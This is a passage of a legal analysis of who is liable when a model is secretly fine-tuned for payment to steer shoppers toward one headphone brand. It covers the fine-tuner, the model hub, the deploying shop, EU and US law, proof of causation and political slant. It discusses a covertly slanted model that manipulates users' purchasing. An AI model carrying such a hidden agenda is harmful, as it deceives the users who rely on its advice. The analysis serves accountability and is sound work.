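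| Fine-tuner | Probably, because of the payment | To the shop directly, and to shoppers through the model | Generally no, but the fine-tuner did | Open-source exemptions and the licence's disclaimer |
| Hub | Yes, but it doesn't sell headphones | No, unless it vouches for the model | Usually yes | Section 230 in the US, the hosting exemption in the EU |
| Shop | Yes | Yes, in its own assistant's answers | Disputed in the US, probably not in the EU | Its ignorance, in some proceedings |

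Ostrel has the weakest defence, even if it wrote none of the assistant's advice. The FTC's Guides make advertisers responsible for undisclosed connections to their endorsers, and an advertiser may be liable even when the endorser isn't. European law similarly treats someone who acts on a trader's behalf as a trader. Ostrel would have a stronger defence if an affiliate marketer had slanted the model without its knowledge. Under the Guides, advertisers should instruct and monitor the people who promote their products, and good-faith efforts to do so reduce the risk of enforcement but don't guarantee immunity.

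The fine-tuner might claim to be a hobbyist and not a trader. In a 2018 case about a woman who had posted eight items for sale online, the Court of Justice held that national courts must decide whether someone is a trader from the circumstances, including whether the person sought a profit. A $5,000 fee makes the hobbyist claim hard to defend, especially as the fine-tuner was acting for Ostrel.

A better argument for the fine-tuner is that it dealt only with businesses. The EU directive doesn't protect the shop, because the shop is not a consumer, and the fine-tuner had no contact with shoppers. But the whole purpose of the work was to promote headphones to consumers, and the directive covers any conduct by a trader directly connected with such promotion. If the argument succeeded, the shop could still use the separate laws against misleading business customers, or sue for fraud.

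### When a hub is liable

In the United States, the hub would rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The fine-tuner provided the weights, so a claim that the hub should have removed them would probably fail.

Section 230 doesn't protect statements the hub makes itself, such as a badge declaring a model unbiased. It also didn't protect LeadClick, a company that managed a network of affiliate marketers, some of whom advertised weight-loss products through fake news sites. A federal appeals court ruled against LeadClick in 2016 because the company knew about the deception and either took part in it or had the power to control it. A hub that only stores files is very different from LeadClick, but one that promoted a model after learning about Ostrel's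 payment would be more like it.

The shop could try to use section 230 as well, since the law also protects users of online services, and argue that the slant came from the fine-tuner's weights. The obvious reply is that the assistant composed a new answer on the shop's own website, using the shop's prompt and catalogue, so the shop helped to create it. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that section 230 might not protect AI-generated content, but the court didn't decide the point. No court appears to have ruled on preferences in downloaded weights.

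The EU's hosting exemption, in the Digital Services Act, depends more directly on what the hub knows. A hub is not liable for what a user uploads if it doesn't know about the illegal material and acts quickly once it finds out. It has no general duty to search for such material. A complaint from the public counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis.

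A tester's report that a model favours Ostrel by 15 points would probably not meet this standard by itself, because the slant could be accidental and legal, but it probably would with a copy of the contract attached. Hubs therefore have little legal reason to test what models recommend, and a statistical finding alone may not oblige them to act.

### The shop that didn't know

A business can break European consumer law by misleading customers even if it acts in good faith. In the 2013 case *CHS Tour Services*, an Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels were available on certain dates only through its brochure. The hotels had promised this in writing and then broken the promise. The Court of Justice held that the advertising could be unfair even though the agency had taken all the professional care required. If the electronics shop advertises "impartial advice", it could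 similarly be in breach because the claim is false.

If the shop makes no such claim, it is in a better position. It would then be accused of hiding a commercial purpose, but its own purpose, selling headphones, was obvious, and the hidden purpose was Ostrel's. A regulator might answer that the rule concerns what the customer can see, and that the customer could not see the sponsorship. Both readings fit the directive's wording.

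American law is less clear. The FTC's Guides describe a dermatologist who recommends a product after the manufacturer has concealed an unfavourable study. The manufacturer is liable, but the dermatologist isn't, because they had no reason to know the claim was deceptive. The shop could compare itself to the dermatologist, but that example concerns endorsers, and the FTC can accuse a seller of deceiving its own customers without proving that the seller knew. An agency with limited staff would be more likely to pursue Ostrel than the shop.

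The shop is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind courts in the United States or Europe, but they might well reason the same way.

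Once the shop discovers the slant, it can no longer plead ignorance. It should stop using the model for recommendations but keep the exact file, the template, the model card and any lawfully held customer records. These may be the only evidence of what happened, and the fine-tuner could delete the original. If the shop keeps the assistant running because headphone sales are good, it has knowingly adopted the slant. In Britain, a business that took all reasonable precautions has a defence against criminal charges, so records of tests before launch could also help.

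### Open-source exemptions and disclaimers

The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from the ban on manipulation. Developers of open-weight general-purpose models are also exempt from some of the act's documentation duties, unless their models pose systemic risks. A small fine-tune would seldom trigger those duties. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

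Under the act's recitals, the open-source exceptions don't cover components that are sold or "otherwise" monetized. Uploading a model to an open repository doesn't count as monetization. Ostrel's secret payment might, because the fine-tuner earned $5,000 from the release. But the recitals' examples concern charges to users, such as paid support, and anyone could download this model for free. No court has decided whether a free model loses the exceptions if it has a hidden sponsor.

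Licences usually contain disclaimers too. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open-weight models, provides the work "as is", without warranties. This could make it harder for the shop to recover its losses from the fine-tuner, but it doesn't bind a regulator or the customer, who never agreed to it. The licence's limit on damages also has exceptions where the law requires them, such as for deliberate acts, which plainly include secretly slanting a model for money.

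### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault, and a contract can't remove that right. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies non-commercially, but a business that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

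The directive will rarely help a customer who bought the wrong headphones, because it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A claim over a steered health assistant would be more realistic, for example if it recommended a sponsor's supplement in place of effective medicine and the user became seriously ill.

Even then, the user's claim might fail. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing dangerously wrong health advice was not a defective product under the old directive, and the new directive's recitals state that information is not a product. The assistant's developer would therefore argue that the harm came from information, while the user would argue that it came from software that was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The user's argument seems stronger when someone has altered the software to give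 worse advice, but courts have not yet considered it.

### Proving payment and its effect

Counting a model's answers can show that it favours Ostrel, but not that Ostrel paid for it. The EU's bans on paid editorial content and paid rankings both require evidence of payment. Section 5 doesn't strictly require such evidence, but without a payment or some other hidden commercial purpose, the FTC would struggle to explain how an ordinary bias misled anyone.

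Regulators can demand contracts, bank records and messages, but they need a reason to start looking and someone they can reach. A fine-tuner who uses a false name and takes payment in cryptocurrency from another country may give them neither. A regulator would probably make more progress with a disgruntled insider than with a statistical test, though the test would help show that the insider was telling the truth.

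EU authorities can require traders to prove their factual claims. If the shop advertises impartial recommendations, it may have to produce evidence that they are impartial. This partly avoids the problem of finding the payment, but it puts the burden of proof on the shop, which is the party least likely to know about the payment.

The next step is to show that the hidden payment mattered. In the United States, the FTC presumes that express claims and implied claims the seller intended to make are material. Sayyed points out that the FTC's own policy calls for "special caution" with other implied claims. The bookshop experiment provides evidence for both sides. Some participants gave up their book once they learned it was sponsored, but labels barely reduced the share who chose a promoted one. Ostrel's lawyers would cite the finding on labels to argue that disclosure would have made no difference.

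An individual customer has an additional problem, because an unsteered model might have recommended Ostrel anyway. If steering only adds recommendations, the share of them that it caused is:

share caused by steering = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

With the earlier rates of 20% for the reference model (p₀) and 35% for the steered one (p₁), the share is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A customer who received an Ostrel recommendation therefore couldn't show from these figures alone that steering probably caused it, even with perfect proof that the model was slanted. The share exceeds one half only if the steered model's rate is above 40%, twice the reference rate.

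The customer would also have to show a loss, which may be hard if the headphones work well and cost only a few dollars more than the alternative. A regulator can act without identifying a particular victim. A competing brand might plausibly sue too, since it could add up lost sales across thousands of customers and pay experts to measure them. Competitors can bring unfair-competition cases in many EU countries, and American law lets them sue over false advertising. An American court would expect a false or misleading statement, though, and a recommendation like "try Ostrel" may not qualify.

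### Why political slant mostly falls outside these laws

A political slant can mislead as many people as a commercial one without breaking consumer law, which regulates trade. The EU directive applies only to conduct connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and DeepSeek's answer about the history of Taiwan doesn't promote a product. The FTC's native-advertising statement is similarly limited to commercial speech.

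A company that secretly trains a model to favour one party and then sells it as politically neutral has made a false claim about its product. Paid political promotion may also come under an EU regulation that has required labels on political advertising since October 2025. The regulation was written for campaign adverts, and nobody appears to have tested whether it applies to model weights.

The FTC's proposal would go further by treating undisclosed ideological aims in general as potential deception. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the underlying idea that the integrity of AI systems is a matter for consumer protection. People use chatbots for medical, legal and financial questions, where any hidden agenda could hurt them.

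The main objection in the United States is the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference. Misleading commercial speech gets no protection, so a ban on secretly paid recommendations is fairly safe from that objection. Political speech has the strongest protection. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

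Courts have not decided how far the First Amendment protects an AI model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's speech can itself be expression, and that the government may not step in to correct a balance of speech it dislikes. A developer could argue that training a model involves similar editorial choices. An opponent could reply that nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a separate opinion, asking whether a person has made an expressive choice if a language model decides which posts to remove. The ACLU (2026) says that some uses of AI models are protected speech or editorial activity and others are not.

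Sayyed warns that a court could conclude the FTC is using deception law to police opinions. The FTC's examples all concern left-leaning aims, such as correcting "historical injustices", while its proposal exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why those don't also defeat the user's purpose. Distortion can also be hard to prove. A tester can check whether a model gave the right boiling point of water, but a request for marriage advice or a persuasive essay has no single accurate answer to compare the response with. Sayyed would limit enforcement to verifiable claims, such as those about whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to.

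The US government has more freedom when it is the customer. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and guidance from December 2025 directs agencies to put these requirements into contracts. The order binds agencies and, through those contracts, their suppliers, but it gives shoppers no rights and private shops no duties.

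The order is arguably not neutral itself, since it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models must avoid. But developers may build in a partisan judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it. A supplier could therefore sell an agency a model with an openly declared political position if it met the order's other requirements. By contrast, the paid headphone rankings in the FTC's Guides would remain deceptive even with a disclosure.
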